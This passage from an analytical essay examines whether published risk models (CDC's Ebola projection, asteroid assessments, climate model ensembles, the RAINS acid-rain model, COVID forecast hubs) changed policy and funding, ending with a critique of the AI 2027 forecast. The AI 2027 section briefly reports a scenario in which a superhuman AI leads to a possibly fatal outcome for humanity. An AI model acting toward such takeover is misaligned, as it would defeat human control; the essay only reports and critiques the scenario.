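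6 × (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.03 + 0.82 × 0.3) ≈ 1.5 people

and the epidemic grew. If 25% were in treatment units and 45% in safer conditions at home, the average would fall to about 0.65 and the epidemic would shrink. The same model that produced 1.4 million cases also showed the epidemic almost over by January 20 if about 70% of patients were in one of these two settings by late December.

The large number depended on two assumptions. The first was that nobody, including the people at risk of catching Ebola, would do anything more about it, which gave 550,000 reported cases in the model. The second was that there were another 1.5 unreported cases for every reported one, so Meltzer and colleagues multiplied by 2.5. They got this factor by comparing the model's estimate of the number of hospital beds in use on August 28 with experts' estimates of the actual number. They acknowledged that the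 factor was based on a single day and on expert opinion.

The model's biggest problem was how far ahead it projected. About two weeks after its last data, its estimates were only 9% too high for Liberia and 8% too low for Sierra Leone. The modelers warned that it might be better to limit projections to about three months, but the headline projection was for a date almost five months after the data ended. Cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days. Over 145 days, cases that double every 15 days grow more than five times as much as cases that double every 20.

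CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compared the forecasts with reported cases, without the correction for under-reporting:

| Country | Forecast for December 27, 2014 | Reported by then |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

The forecast for Liberia was 28 times too high, but the one for Sierra Leone was too low. By the end of the epidemic, the three worst-hit countries (Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone) had reported 28,616 cases and 11,310 deaths, according to CDC's *2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2016).

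The Liberian forecast shouldn't be called wrong just because people acted to prevent what it predicted. But a warning can never fail if it also counts as a success whenever the disaster doesn't happen, so the timing matters. According to CDC's own figures, new cases in Liberia peaked at about 600 a week in mid-September, before CDC published the forecast. Changes already under way must have started the turnaround.

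Other forecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 modelling studies and found that 18 of 22 forecasts that assumed no new measures were too high. Errors grew with each extra week of forecast and were far smaller in models in which growth slowed over time. WHO forecast only as far as early November and didn't correct for under-reporting. Its forecast was 21,000 cases, according to *CDC's top disease modeler courts controversy* (Salt Lake Tribune, 2015), but it had counted 13,567 by the end of October, according to *Models overestimate Ebola cases* (Butler, 2014).

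CDC tried to stop people from taking the worst case as its prediction. At the press briefing, transcribed in CDC's *Update on Ebola Response Tool* (2014), its director, Tom Frieden, said he was confident that the most dire projections wouldn't come true. When a reporter asked about the numbers, he answered, "These are not projections", although he had just used that word. He also accepted that coverage would inevitably focus on the largest number. An accompanying page, CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014), called the estimates "a warning and a call to action", which probably didn't help readers treat them as one scenario among several.

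Columbia Journalism Review criticised journalists for treating the worst case as quite probable, citing a *Wall Street Journal* video called "Stopping Ebola from Striking 1.4 Million People". The criticism was fair, but it rested partly on an unfair comparison. The Review pointed out that infections were nowhere near 21,000 by September 28. CDC's estimate of 21,000 was for September 30 and included unreported cases, so a count of reported cases couldn't refute it.

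The order of events makes it hard to credit the published number with the money:

| Date in 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 16 | President Obama announces a major increase in American help |
| September 23 | CDC publishes the projection |
| End of September | Doctors diagnose the first case in the United States, in Dallas |
| November 4 | *Nature* reports that models have overestimated cases |
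| November 5 | Obama asks Congress for $6.18 billion |
| November | Frieden tells a Senate hearing that the summer's projections won't come true |
| December 16 | Obama signs a law that includes $5.4 billion for Ebola |

A week before the projection came out, Obama warned that "hundreds of thousands" could become infected, as Live Science's *Ebola Outbreak 'Spiraling Out of Control,' President Obama Says* reported. He also promised a military command centre in Liberia, an effort that would involve an estimated 3,000 American troops, according to Air Force Medicine.

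The model could still have influenced that decision, because officials had it before the public did. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues write in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that CDC was using its models by early September, and that CDC leaders and other officials recommended a rapid increase in aid partly because of the models. By March 2015, ten countries had given about $2.2 billion, almost half of it from the United States. But the modellers were assessing their own work, and they mention a United Nations estimate of what the response needed as another influence.

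Health officials also used the published worst case when they asked for money and staff, according to the Portland Press Herald. The article quotes Keiji Fukuda of WHO, who thought the number had "galvanized countries". Fukuda was close to the negotiations, but he was also a former colleague of Martin Meltzer, the lead modeller. Nobody knows what those countries would have given without the published number.

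The 1.4 million figure can't have been Congress's main reason by the time it voted. Medical Xpress (2014) and other outlets had reported Frieden's statement to the Senate weeks earlier. By then, Americans also had cases at home to worry about. *Overview, Control Strategies, and Lessons Learned in the CDC Response* describes widespread public alarm after doctors diagnosed Ebola in Dallas and New York, although the country had only four confirmed cases by the end of October.

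Towers, Afzal and colleagues (2015), in *Mass Media and the Contagion of Fear*, estimated that Americans searched Google for "Ebola" 26.1 million times in the six weeks to October 31. Their model of how television coverage leads to searches and tweets explained 65 to 76% of the day-to-day variation. Coverage and searches may both have followed the same events, so this doesn't prove that television caused the searches. Only 22,200 searches were for "Do I have Ebola", so most people were probably curious rather than afraid that they were ill. Towers and colleagues didn't estimate the effect of the projection itself.

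The domestic cases had some influence on how Congress divided the money. Obama asked for $166 million to train and equip American hospitals and create regional treatment centres, and Congress gave $576 million. It refused his $1.54 billion contingency fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2015 Funding to Counter Ebola and the Islamic State (IS)*. But KFF's *The U.S. Response to Ebola* reports that 69% of the total went to international efforts, so fear of Ebola at home doesn't explain everything. Stopping the disease in Africa would also protect Americans, so we can't tell how much of the international funding came from sympathy and how much from self-interest.

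The Ebola model probably had its greatest effect inside the government in early September, when officials were deciding how large the response should be. It showed them the effect of delay. In one scenario, starting to expand treatment 30 days later raised the peak from 1,335 new cases a day to 4,178. *The Limits to Growth* had also warned about delay, but the Ebola model gave officials a target, 70% of patients, that they could use to plan beds, staff and a budget.

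### Asteroids

Asteroid forecasts rest on well-understood physics. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), a report by NASA's inspector general, says that the asteroid Apophis will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029. Apophis is larger than the Empire State Building. When astronomers first worked out its orbit in December 2004, they briefly gave it a 2.7% chance of hitting Earth on that pass, then ruled out that impact after more observations.

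The danger from undiscovered asteroids is statistical. Suppose an impact that would kill a billion people happens once in a million years. The average is 1,000 deaths a year, though almost every year has none. If astronomers find 90% of the asteroids that could do this and none is on course to hit Earth, the estimate falls to 100 a year. The death toll is the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody has ever observed such an impact. An average is also hard to picture, and telescopes compete for money with causes whose victims are already known.

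Several events have made the danger of an impact easier to imagine. In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks that amateur astronomers could see. Within days a committee of the House of Representatives told NASA to plan a search for large objects near Earth, and in 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of those at least a kilometre across. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded without warning over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. More than 1,000 people were injured, and broken glass caused most of the injuries.

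NASA's spending on planetary defence, its name for this work, rose much later than the first of these events:

| Year | Approximate spending | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Under $4 million | Comet impacts on Jupiter in 1994; a new search target from Congress in 2005 |
| 2012 | $20 million | White House proposal in 2010 for a fivefold increase |
| 2014 | $40 million | Chelyabinsk explosion in 2013 |
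| 2019 | $150 million | Work on a spacecraft to deflect an asteroid |
| 2024 | $200 million | Work on a new asteroid-hunting space telescope |

The 2009 and 2019 figures are from The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, and the 2024 figure is from its *Day of Action Deep Prep*, a guide for people who lobby Congress. The society campaigns for this spending.

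The comet impacts on Jupiter drew attention, as the theory of focusing events predicts, but they brought little money. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of objects at least 460 feet (140 metres) across by 2020, but for the next five years NASA spent less on the search than on travel for its headquarters staff. As late as 2014, NASA's Office of Inspector General found only one full-time employee overseeing the programme.

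The Chelyabinsk meteor can't explain the first large increase, because the White House proposed it three years before the meteor. A published assessment may have helped. In January 2010 the National Research Council set out what NASA could do about asteroids with $10 million, $50 million or $250 million a year, which gave officials costed options as well as a description of the danger. But Obama also wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid, which required finding a suitable one, so the increase is hard to attribute to the assessment alone. The increase after 2013 is hard to attribute for a similar reason, since NASA was then planning to capture an asteroid or part of one. Most of the later growth paid for spacecraft, which cost far more than telescope time.

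Spending didn't follow the estimated danger either. By about 2011 astronomers had found more than 90% of the kilometre-sized objects, which greatly reduced the estimated risk from the most destructive impacts, yet most of the money came afterwards. This may have been sensible, because smaller asteroids are far more numerous and can still destroy a city, but the budget can't be explained simply as a response to alarming estimates.

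The 2025 alarm over asteroid 2024 YR4 was a chance to observe the effects of a rising risk estimate. Astronomers found the asteroid in late 2024, estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres across, and calculated a small chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032. Such odds usually fall to zero within days, according to The Space Review (2025), but these rose above 1% and reached 3.1% in February before falling almost to zero.

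A careful estimate can rise like this as new observations narrow the asteroid's possible path. Suppose the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is 1.3%. If new observations halve the line and Earth is still on it, the chance doubles to 2.5%. If the next observations shorten the line again and leave Earth outside it, the chance drops to zero. Someone who saw only the numbers might wrongly think the astronomers had changed their minds twice.

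Funding didn't increase immediately. A few months after the alarm, the Trump administration proposed cutting NASA's budget by 24% and its science programmes, which include planetary defence, by 47%. Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder* describes a hearing at which members of Congress objected. NASA OIG reported that the request would also end a mission to explore Apophis. Congress makes the final decision on such requests, and the proposed cuts were too broad to show what officials thought of the asteroid.

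Planetary defence has faced this problem before, despite much stronger support. SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* reports that in 2022 a National Academies survey of planetary science fully endorsed the asteroid-hunting telescope NEO Surveyor, while NASA's budget request proposed delaying it by two years. Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* describes planetary defence as one of the few causes with strong support from both American parties. It is easy to support a programme that costs so little, but that support doesn't stop a budget office from looking for savings.

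### Forgotten models

These cases are well known partly because something memorable followed publication, such as a bestseller, a public quarrel or a vote in Congress. Nothing like that happens after most risk models are published. Chretien and colleagues found 66 published modelling studies of a single epidemic, and few people outside the field could name any except the CDC's.

This makes it impossible to work out a success rate from famous examples. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 risk models and new funding follows 20 of them. If historians write about 15 of those 20 and only five of the other 980, three-quarters of the case histories will be about models that were followed by funding, although only 2% of all the models were. Adding ten more famous cases wouldn't help if historians chose them in the same way.

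Some of the missing models could also have been successful. From September 2014, CDC's modellers wrote weekly memos for the agency's leaders, estimating how many patients needed a bed. Chretien and colleagues mention other modellers who helped with the Ebola response and never published their results. Such work could have led officials to move staff and money without anyone outside government noticing, so a history of famous models may exaggerate how much publicity matters.

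A fairer study would start with a complete list of models, such as those 66 Ebola papers or every asteroid assessment that NASA commissioned, drawn up before anyone knew which had mattered. Researchers could then search for each model in budget requests, official emails and the minutes of meetings, and compare decisions where officials had a model with similar decisions where they had none. They would still miss models that nobody wrote down, but they would at least count the recorded models that had no influence.

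## Many models side by side: climate, acid rain and epidemics

Combining several models of the same danger might make the forecast more accurate than most of the individual ones, make people find it more credible, and lead governments to spend more. Climate science, the European talks on acid rain and the COVID-19 pandemic offer some evidence on each of these benefits, though far more on accuracy than on spending.

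### How climate scientists compare models

The World Climate Research Programme, an international body that coordinates research, started the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) in 1995. About 50 groups took part in its sixth phase, whose results fed into the IPCC's 2021 report. The comparison works like this:

1. Researchers who model energy and the economy write a small set of scenarios for emissions up to 2100.
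2. They convert the emissions into amounts of greenhouse gases and other pollutants in the air.
3. Each group feeds the same amounts into its own climate model, which divides the atmosphere and oceans into cells and calculates how heat, air and water move between them.
4. The groups put their results in a public archive, in a standard format.

Every group uses the same inputs, so differences between their results within a scenario come from the models or natural variability, not from different guesses about coal use. The groups also simulate the climate since 1850, so anyone can check the models against what happened.

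In its 2013 report, the IPCC mostly treated the models as equals and took the range covering the middle 90% of their results. Under the highest scenario, this was 2.6 to 4.8°C of warming between the end of the 20th century and the end of the 21st. But the IPCC called the range only "likely" (at least a 66% chance), because all the models could share the same mistakes.

### One model, one vote

The Swiss climate scientist Reto Knutti criticised treating all climate models equally in *The end of model democracy?* (2010). Modelling groups borrow code and ideas from each other, so two models may agree because they are nearly the same. Some models also reproduce the observed climate much better than others. Pennell and Reichler estimated in 2011 that 24 climate models contained only about as much independent information as eight. Averaging models helps less when their errors are correlated.

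Knutti and several colleagues later proposed giving each model i a weight proportional to

exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / [1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)]

Dᵢ is the distance between model i's results and observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between model i's results and model j's. The sum covers all the other models. One σ sets how quickly the weight falls as a model's results get further from observations, and the other sets how similar two models must be to count as related.

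Suppose ten models fit the observations equally well. Five are copies of one another and predict 5°C of warming, while the other five are unrelated and each predict 3°C. If all ten have equal weight, the average is 4°C. The formula gives each copy a fifth of the weight of an unrelated model, so the five copies together count as one model out of six, and the average falls to about 3.3°C.

Knutti also explained why weighting is risky. Someone has to decide which observations matter, and a model that gets today's rainfall right may still be wrong about future warming. Badly chosen weights can give a worse result than a simple average.

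The newest climate models made the problem urgent. *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka et al., 2020) compared how much eventual warming 27 of them projected if carbon dioxide doubled. The results ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C, with ten models above 4.5°C. The high values arose mainly because some groups had changed how their models handled clouds, so the simulated clouds reflected less sunlight as the world warmed. Several of the hottest models also simulated more warming in recent decades than thermometers had recorded.

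The IPCC therefore abandoned the simple average for its 2021 projections of global temperature. It combined the models with evidence from recent warming, the distant past and the physics of clouds, and concluded that a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide would very likely cause 2 to 5°C of warming. In a 2022 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and others warned that many researchers studying the effects of climate change still averaged all the models, and so reported results that looked worse than the IPCC's.

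The comparison project improved accuracy here more by checking the models against each other than by averaging their results. By running the same experiment on every model, researchers could see which ones were unusual and trace the reason to clouds. A group working alone with one hot model might have taken much longer to notice that it was unusual.

### The dispute over RCP8.5

Even if all these models represent the physics correctly, their results can mislead people if the emissions they start from are unrealistic. The RCP8.5 scenario, named after 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre in 2100, was the highest of four that the IPCC used in 2013. Its creators did not assign it a probability, but many researchers and journalists described it as "business as usual", meaning what would happen without new climate policies.

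In 2020, Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this in *Emissions – the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*. RCP8.5 assumes the world will burn about five times as much coal by 2100, although coal use had been roughly flat for years. They thought policies at the time would lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C in the scenario.

Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 on the grounds that total carbon dioxide emissions between 2005 and 2020 were within 1% of the scenario's total. This is weak evidence about 2100, because the scenarios had barely diverged by 2020. Attempts to test *The Limits to Growth* against recent data have the same problem. There are good reasons to run RCP8.5, but they don't justify calling it the expected future. Thawing permafrost or other feedbacks could add greenhouse gases that the emissions scenarios leave out, and an extreme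 scenario makes it easier for scientists to distinguish the effects of warming from ordinary variations in the weather.

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which used RCP8.5 as an example of how agencies had misled the public. The order repeated the point about coal and told agencies to be open about how likely their scenarios are. Hausfather and Peters would agree with much of that. But the order put political appointees in charge of enforcing its standards, and thousands of scientists signed a letter against it.

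The latest scenarios, for the seventh phase of CMIP, leave out emissions as high as those in RCP8.5. Detlef van Vuuren and the other designers call such emissions implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent trends. Their highest scenario has lower emissions and describes a world that abandons many of its current policies.

Open criticism led scientists to find the problem and change the scenarios, but this took years, and in the meantime opponents of climate policy could quote the critics. Running dozens of models on RCP8.5 did not prevent this, because they all started from the same emissions.

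### One agreed model for acid rain

Sulphur from power stations can fall as acid rain hundreds of miles away, often in another country. In 1985 many European countries agreed in Helsinki to cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30% from 1980 levels. The target was simple but arbitrary, since it didn't depend on where the sulphur landed or how much each cut would cost.

For the next agreement, negotiators used a model called RAINS. It came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna with members from both sides of the Cold War. RAINS looked for the cheapest set of national emissions that would protect soils and lakes across Europe:

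minimise Σ Cᵢ(Eᵢ), subject to Σ tᵢⱼEᵢ + bⱼ ≤ Lⱼ for every map square j

Cᵢ(Eᵢ) is country i's cost of cutting its emissions to Eᵢ, and tᵢⱼ is the share of those emissions that lands in square j. The term bⱼ is background sulphur that no country's cuts can remove, and Lⱼ is the limit for square j.

Suppose a forest receives 80 tonnes of sulphur a year but can tolerate only 55. Full protection was too expensive in parts of Europe, so the negotiators aimed to close 60% of the gap between the sulphur that fell in 1990 and what nature could tolerate. Here that means 15 fewer tonnes landing on the forest. Countries A and B each emit 100 tonnes, and 30 of A's tonnes and 50 of B's land on the forest. Cutting a tonne costs $500 in A and $1,000 in B. The cheapest solution is for A to cut 50 tonnes, which costs $25,000. Cutting both countries' emissions by the same percentage, as in Helsinki, would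 cost about $28,000.

Country A may object to paying to save a forest in country B, and the model can't settle that dispute. Governments bargained over the results before they signed the protocol in Oslo in June 1994. Britain, for example, accepted an 80% cut from 1980 levels but got until 2010 to achieve it. Still, the protocol used the model to set different limits for different countries, so the model influenced policy far more directly than *The Limits to Growth* or nuclear winter did.

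The countries trusted RAINS partly because they had helped build it. Their own experts supplied data on emissions and vulnerable soils, and a joint monitoring programme worked out where the sulphur went. If each government had brought its own model, each could have used it to defend the limit it preferred, as American politicians do with rival budget estimates. With one agreed model, the remaining argument was about who should pay.

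Experts also ran two other models, from Imperial College London and the Stockholm Environment Institute, and got broadly similar results. Several models may therefore be useful for checking results, even if negotiators then need to settle on one. The case is stronger evidence that an agreed model can be credible than that it can reduce pollution, because European sulphur emissions were also falling as Eastern European factories closed and power stations switched from coal to gas. AI developers and governments are much further from agreeing on what the danger is, and no monitoring programme can measure it the way chemists measure sulphur.

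### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Pandemic forecasters could check their accuracy every week. In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Hub had received forecasts from 93 primary models by May 2022. Any team could join if it used the right format. The Hub recorded when each forecast arrived, so no team could revise its forecast after seeing the outcome.

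The main four-week ensemble gave every model equal weight and took the median of their forecasts for each place, week and probability level. For example, if five models give a 90% chance that deaths will stay below 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,300 and 5,000 respectively, the ensemble's figure is 1,100, whereas the average would be 1,860 because of one extreme model. Another version used only the ten models that had done best over the previous 12 weeks and gave the better ones more weight.

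The organisers scored the forecasts with a rule that favours narrow ranges but penalises those that miss, so forecasters gain nothing by pretending to be certain. For a range meant to contain the true number 80% of the time, the score is its width plus ten times the distance by which it misses, and lower scores are better. A range of 100 to 200 deaths scores 100 if 180 people die, but 400 if 230 die. A range of 50 to 250 scores 200 in both cases.

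*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (2022) covers forecasts of deaths up to four weeks ahead, made between April 2020 and October 2021. The ensemble had 39% less error than a baseline that carried last week's number forward, and it was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. Of the other 26 models, nine did no better than the baseline, and one had more than three times the baseline's error.

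The best single model had 37% less error than the baseline, so the ensemble was only slightly better. Its advantage was reliability, since it was in the top half more than three-quarters of the time, even though it made the best forecast less often than any other model. An official in 2020 couldn't have known which model would turn out best, but could use the ensemble instead of guessing.

The COVID-19 forecasts were least useful when officials most needed warning. The models tended to forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising, and too many while they were falling. Case forecasts were worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that ranges meant to contain the actual case count 95% of the time did so less than half the time during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. On December 22, 2021,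 as Omicron was spreading, the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts because they were so unreliable.

More teams would probably not have helped much, because most models made the same errors and a later study of American forecasts recommended a minimum of only four validated models. AI forecasters could copy the Hub's fixed format, recorded dates and scoring for questions that are answered often, such as next month's test results, but not for a one-off event such as an AI takeover.

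The Hub's records don't show whether having many models made the public trust the forecasts more. A small sign of public interest comes from covidcompare.io, an independent website that compared models from around the world. *International COVID-19 mortality forecast visualization* (Akre, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports about 4,600 visitors in the site's first six months or so, more than half of them in the first month, after posts on Twitter. Larger sites also compared forecasts, so this count doesn't measure total demand, but it suggests that putting models side by side won't attract many readers by itself.

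### Report 9 and the British modellers

The best-known British model of the pandemic came from Neil Ferguson's group, the Imperial College Covid-19 Response Team. *Report 9*, published on March 16, 2020, estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain if nobody did anything. It estimated that isolating the sick and protecting the old would still leave about 250,000 dead and hospitals with many times more intensive-care patients than beds. The government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact the day the report appeared, and imposed a lockdown on March 23. Many people concluded that the report had changed the government's mind.

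But officials already had similar numbers. Eastern Eye's *Johnson listened to his scientists*, a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes a March 2 report in which the government's modelling committee, SPI-M, warned of more than 500,000 deaths. In a paper dated March 9, Steven Riley, also of Imperial, urged the government to give up its strategy and impose intense controls such as a lockdown, according to Channel 4 News' *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020). On March 10, Ferguson emailed another Imperial paper to Ben Warner, an adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, as a lawyer recounted in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 22 November 2023* (2023).

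The main change by March 16 was in the data. Scientists realised around March 13 that the country had more cases than they had thought, and over the following weekend advisers told Johnson that the existing plan would overwhelm hospitals. Report 9 may have helped the public accept the restrictions, but it can't have been the first warning. Outsiders criticised its computer code only after the decision, and an independent researcher reproduced its main results in June.

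The official inquiry into the pandemic, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in November 2025 that the four British governments had often done "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). Having several models did not prevent this. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) describes how groups from Imperial, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, Warwick, Exeter and elsewhere compared and challenged each other's results. They passed an agreed view to SAGE, the main scientific advisory group, which gave ministers a single summary.

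John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the inquiry that he and his colleagues had been slow to study lockdowns in detail because they weren't sure politicians would accept such radical measures. More models wouldn't have prevented that delay if every group had made the same guess about what politicians would accept. Leon Danon, another modeller, thought that two universities dominated the committee and that a broader group would have given sounder advice.

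Hallett judged that the single summary worked well on balance. By one estimate, it took at most two extra days to produce, and it spared ministers from choosing between experts. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, argued that a prime minister given several opinions would ask which scientist to believe and end up relying on one person. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse objected that leaving out minority views gave ministers too few options. Hallett partly accepted this objection and recommended that future summaries state how confident the group is and explain the main uncertainties.

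Van-Tam's prediction is plausible, but nobody tested it. The experiment with climate negotiators in Paris gives some reason to doubt it, because seeing every model seemed to bring policymakers slightly closer to the forecast. However, those negotiators had time to study a chart and didn't face an urgent decision such as whether to close schools that week.

Some ministers also struggled with basic concepts. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, wrote in his diary in July 2020 that Johnson "just couldn't get" doubling times. Hallett found that ministers often mistook scenarios for forecasts. In autumn 2020 the government used worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown. When fewer people died than in the scenarios, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for bad predictions.

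Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports the Covid inquiry's finding that a compulsory lockdown on or just after March 16 would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. The number comes from modelling. According to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, the statistics regulator complained that the inquiry's summary said modelling "has established" this figure, although the full report was more careful.

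The British case gives some support to the idea that ministers find a joint statement more credible than competing ones, but less to the idea that several models lead to faster action. Modelling may have had a clearer influence later, when ministers had more time. *Chapter 5* of an official technical report on the pandemic credits modelling with influencing the plan for leaving lockdown in spring 2021.

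### Weekly forecasts in Australia

Australian forecasters worked with fewer models and closer contact with officials. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) describes how three teams, later four, produced weekly forecasts under a government contract. Each week the teams reviewed one another's results and decided together which models to include. They gave every team equal weight, because a model's recent ranking didn't predict its next one.

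On days with at least one case, the ensemble was the best or second-best forecast 67% of the time and among the top three 99% of the time. The 99% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the ensemble was usually compared with only three models, and a mixture of models rarely does worse than all of them.

Moss and colleagues changed their charts as they learned how officials read them. Readers could mistake the edge of a shaded range for a possible course of the epidemic, so the team drew a few randomly chosen simulations on top to show that real outbreaks rise and fall inside the range. They also plotted previous forecasts against new data so that officials could see how accurate those had been before trusting the next one. Separate charts showed when the peak might come and how high it might be.

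In June 2022 cases were falling, and the team's forecasts showed them continuing to fall. The team then received genetic data showing that a new variant, Omicron BA.5, was spreading faster than the others. Their next forecast correctly predicted a rise, and Moss and colleagues write that it helped convince officials that the decline wouldn't last. Forecasts for the earlier Omicron wave had been less accurate, and peaks came one to two weeks earlier than predicted. Officials still found it useful to hear that cases would fall within weeks, because staff shortages were disrupting food supplies.

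These are the forecasters' own accounts of their influence, and they had no time to formally test how officials understood the 152 weekly reports. But some of them sat on the committees that used the forecasts, so they were well placed to see what officials asked about. Regular contact may have made the forecasts more credible than extra models would have. It also let the team explain a strange result by pointing to the model that caused it, which is much harder with 93 models.

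### Whether more models brought more money

The evidence on whether models affect funding is weak in all three fields. The Forecast Hub can't have caused the largest early spending, because President Trump signed a $2.2 trillion relief law on March 27, 2020, before the Hub existed. Britain announced on March 20, four days after Report 9, that it would pay the wages of idle workers. But the government was paying for the effects of closing businesses, and would have needed to do so whichever model had led to the closures.

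Forecasting did attract money for more forecasting. In 2021 the CDC set up a permanent centre for predicting outbreaks, with an initial $200 million. As with nuclear winter, though, funding better models is different from funding work to reduce the danger. The pandemic would also have been a good reason to set up the centre even if only one group had published forecasts.

Climate ministers have had access to sets of climate models since the 1990s. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world would invest about $2 trillion in clean energy in 2024, but much of the growth in investment came after solar panels and batteries became cheap. Nobody knows how much less governments and companies would have spent if they had seen five climate models instead of 50.

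The link between models and spending is clearest for acid rain. RAINS estimated what each country's cuts would cost, the protocol set the negotiated cuts as national limits, and power companies then had to pay for cleaner fuel or equipment to remove sulphur from their smoke. The American bank stress tests of 2009 similarly used one official model and gave each bank a separate figure.

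## AI 2027 and the AI scenarios that followed it

*AI 2027* is the AI scenario most like *The Limits to Growth*. It reached a large audience, and critics soon found serious faults in its model. But its authors have kept grading and revising their forecasts in public, so there is a better record than usual of how accurate the forecasts were and how they changed after publication.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* on April 3, 2025. They called the scenario their best guess about the future and said they were not recommending any course of action. Kokotajlo's reputation rested partly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, an August 2021 scenario in which he correctly predicted AI models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping limits on chip exports. Of his co-authors, Lifland led the all-time rankings of a forecasting programme at RAND, a US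 research institute, Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. Scott Alexander, who had once tested essays about AI risk on his blog's readers, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

The AI 2027 team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. Daniel Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025) that the work took five people more than half a year. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. In one, the players used advanced AI to build working lie detectors. Leaders could then check a treaty by questioning each other's officials every day, but the president also used the detectors to test people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said nobody on the team had thought of this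 before the game. Writing a scenario can therefore be useful to the people who write it, even if no reader believes it.

OpenBrain, the company in the story, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. It trains a model called Agent-1 with 200 times as much computing power as OpenAI used for GPT-4. The early chapters are fairly mundane, with AI assistants that can order a burrito but often bungle their tasks. By September 2027, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and the decisions of the next few months determine whether humanity survives. The team wrote the fatal ending first, then added the hopeful one to show how things could also go well from roughly the same starting point.

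### Why the story moves so fast

Five research supplements accompany AI 2027, covering computing power, timelines, takeoff speed, the goals AI systems might develop, and security. In the takeoff forecast, the team estimated that reaching superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help, but only a year or so if AI did the research.

This is where one of the best early objections came in. A few weeks after publication, the group replied to its critics in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. One of them, Steve Newman, had worked out that the forecast needed research to go about 250 times faster, and called it a bet against Amdahl's law. This is a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

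1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If AI makes 95% of research instantaneous and the other 5% takes as long as before, the whole process is only 20 times faster. For it to be 250 times faster, the part that doesn't speed up can be at most 0.4% of the work.

The group endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that once AI is better than the best human researchers at everything, no part of the work has to wait for humans. He accepted that experiments also need computing power, which could still delay the work, but he thought the important question was how much more a brilliant researcher could learn from the same amount of computing. Nobody can measure this yet for researchers better than any human, so the forecast of a year-long takeoff depends on a guess.

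Other objections mattered less. The technology writer Azeem Azhar estimated that President Trump's tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15 to 17%. The group replied that the computing used for the largest AI models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 17% setback would delay this growth by about six weeks.

### A curve that reaches infinity

titotal's most important finding concerned the forecast of when AI would outdo the best programmers. The forecasters gave a weight of about 40% to a curve on which the time horizon of AI systems first takes 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The second doubling takes 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and so on. The total time for n doublings, in months, is

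4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

However large n gets, the total never reaches 45 months. On this curve, AI can do tasks of any length at all, even a million years, in less than four years. The starting point hardly matters, as these times to reach a horizon of about 1,000 hours show:

| Time horizon today | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
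| 15 minutes | 12 | 54 months | 32 months |
| 15 seconds | 17.9 | 81 months | 38 months |
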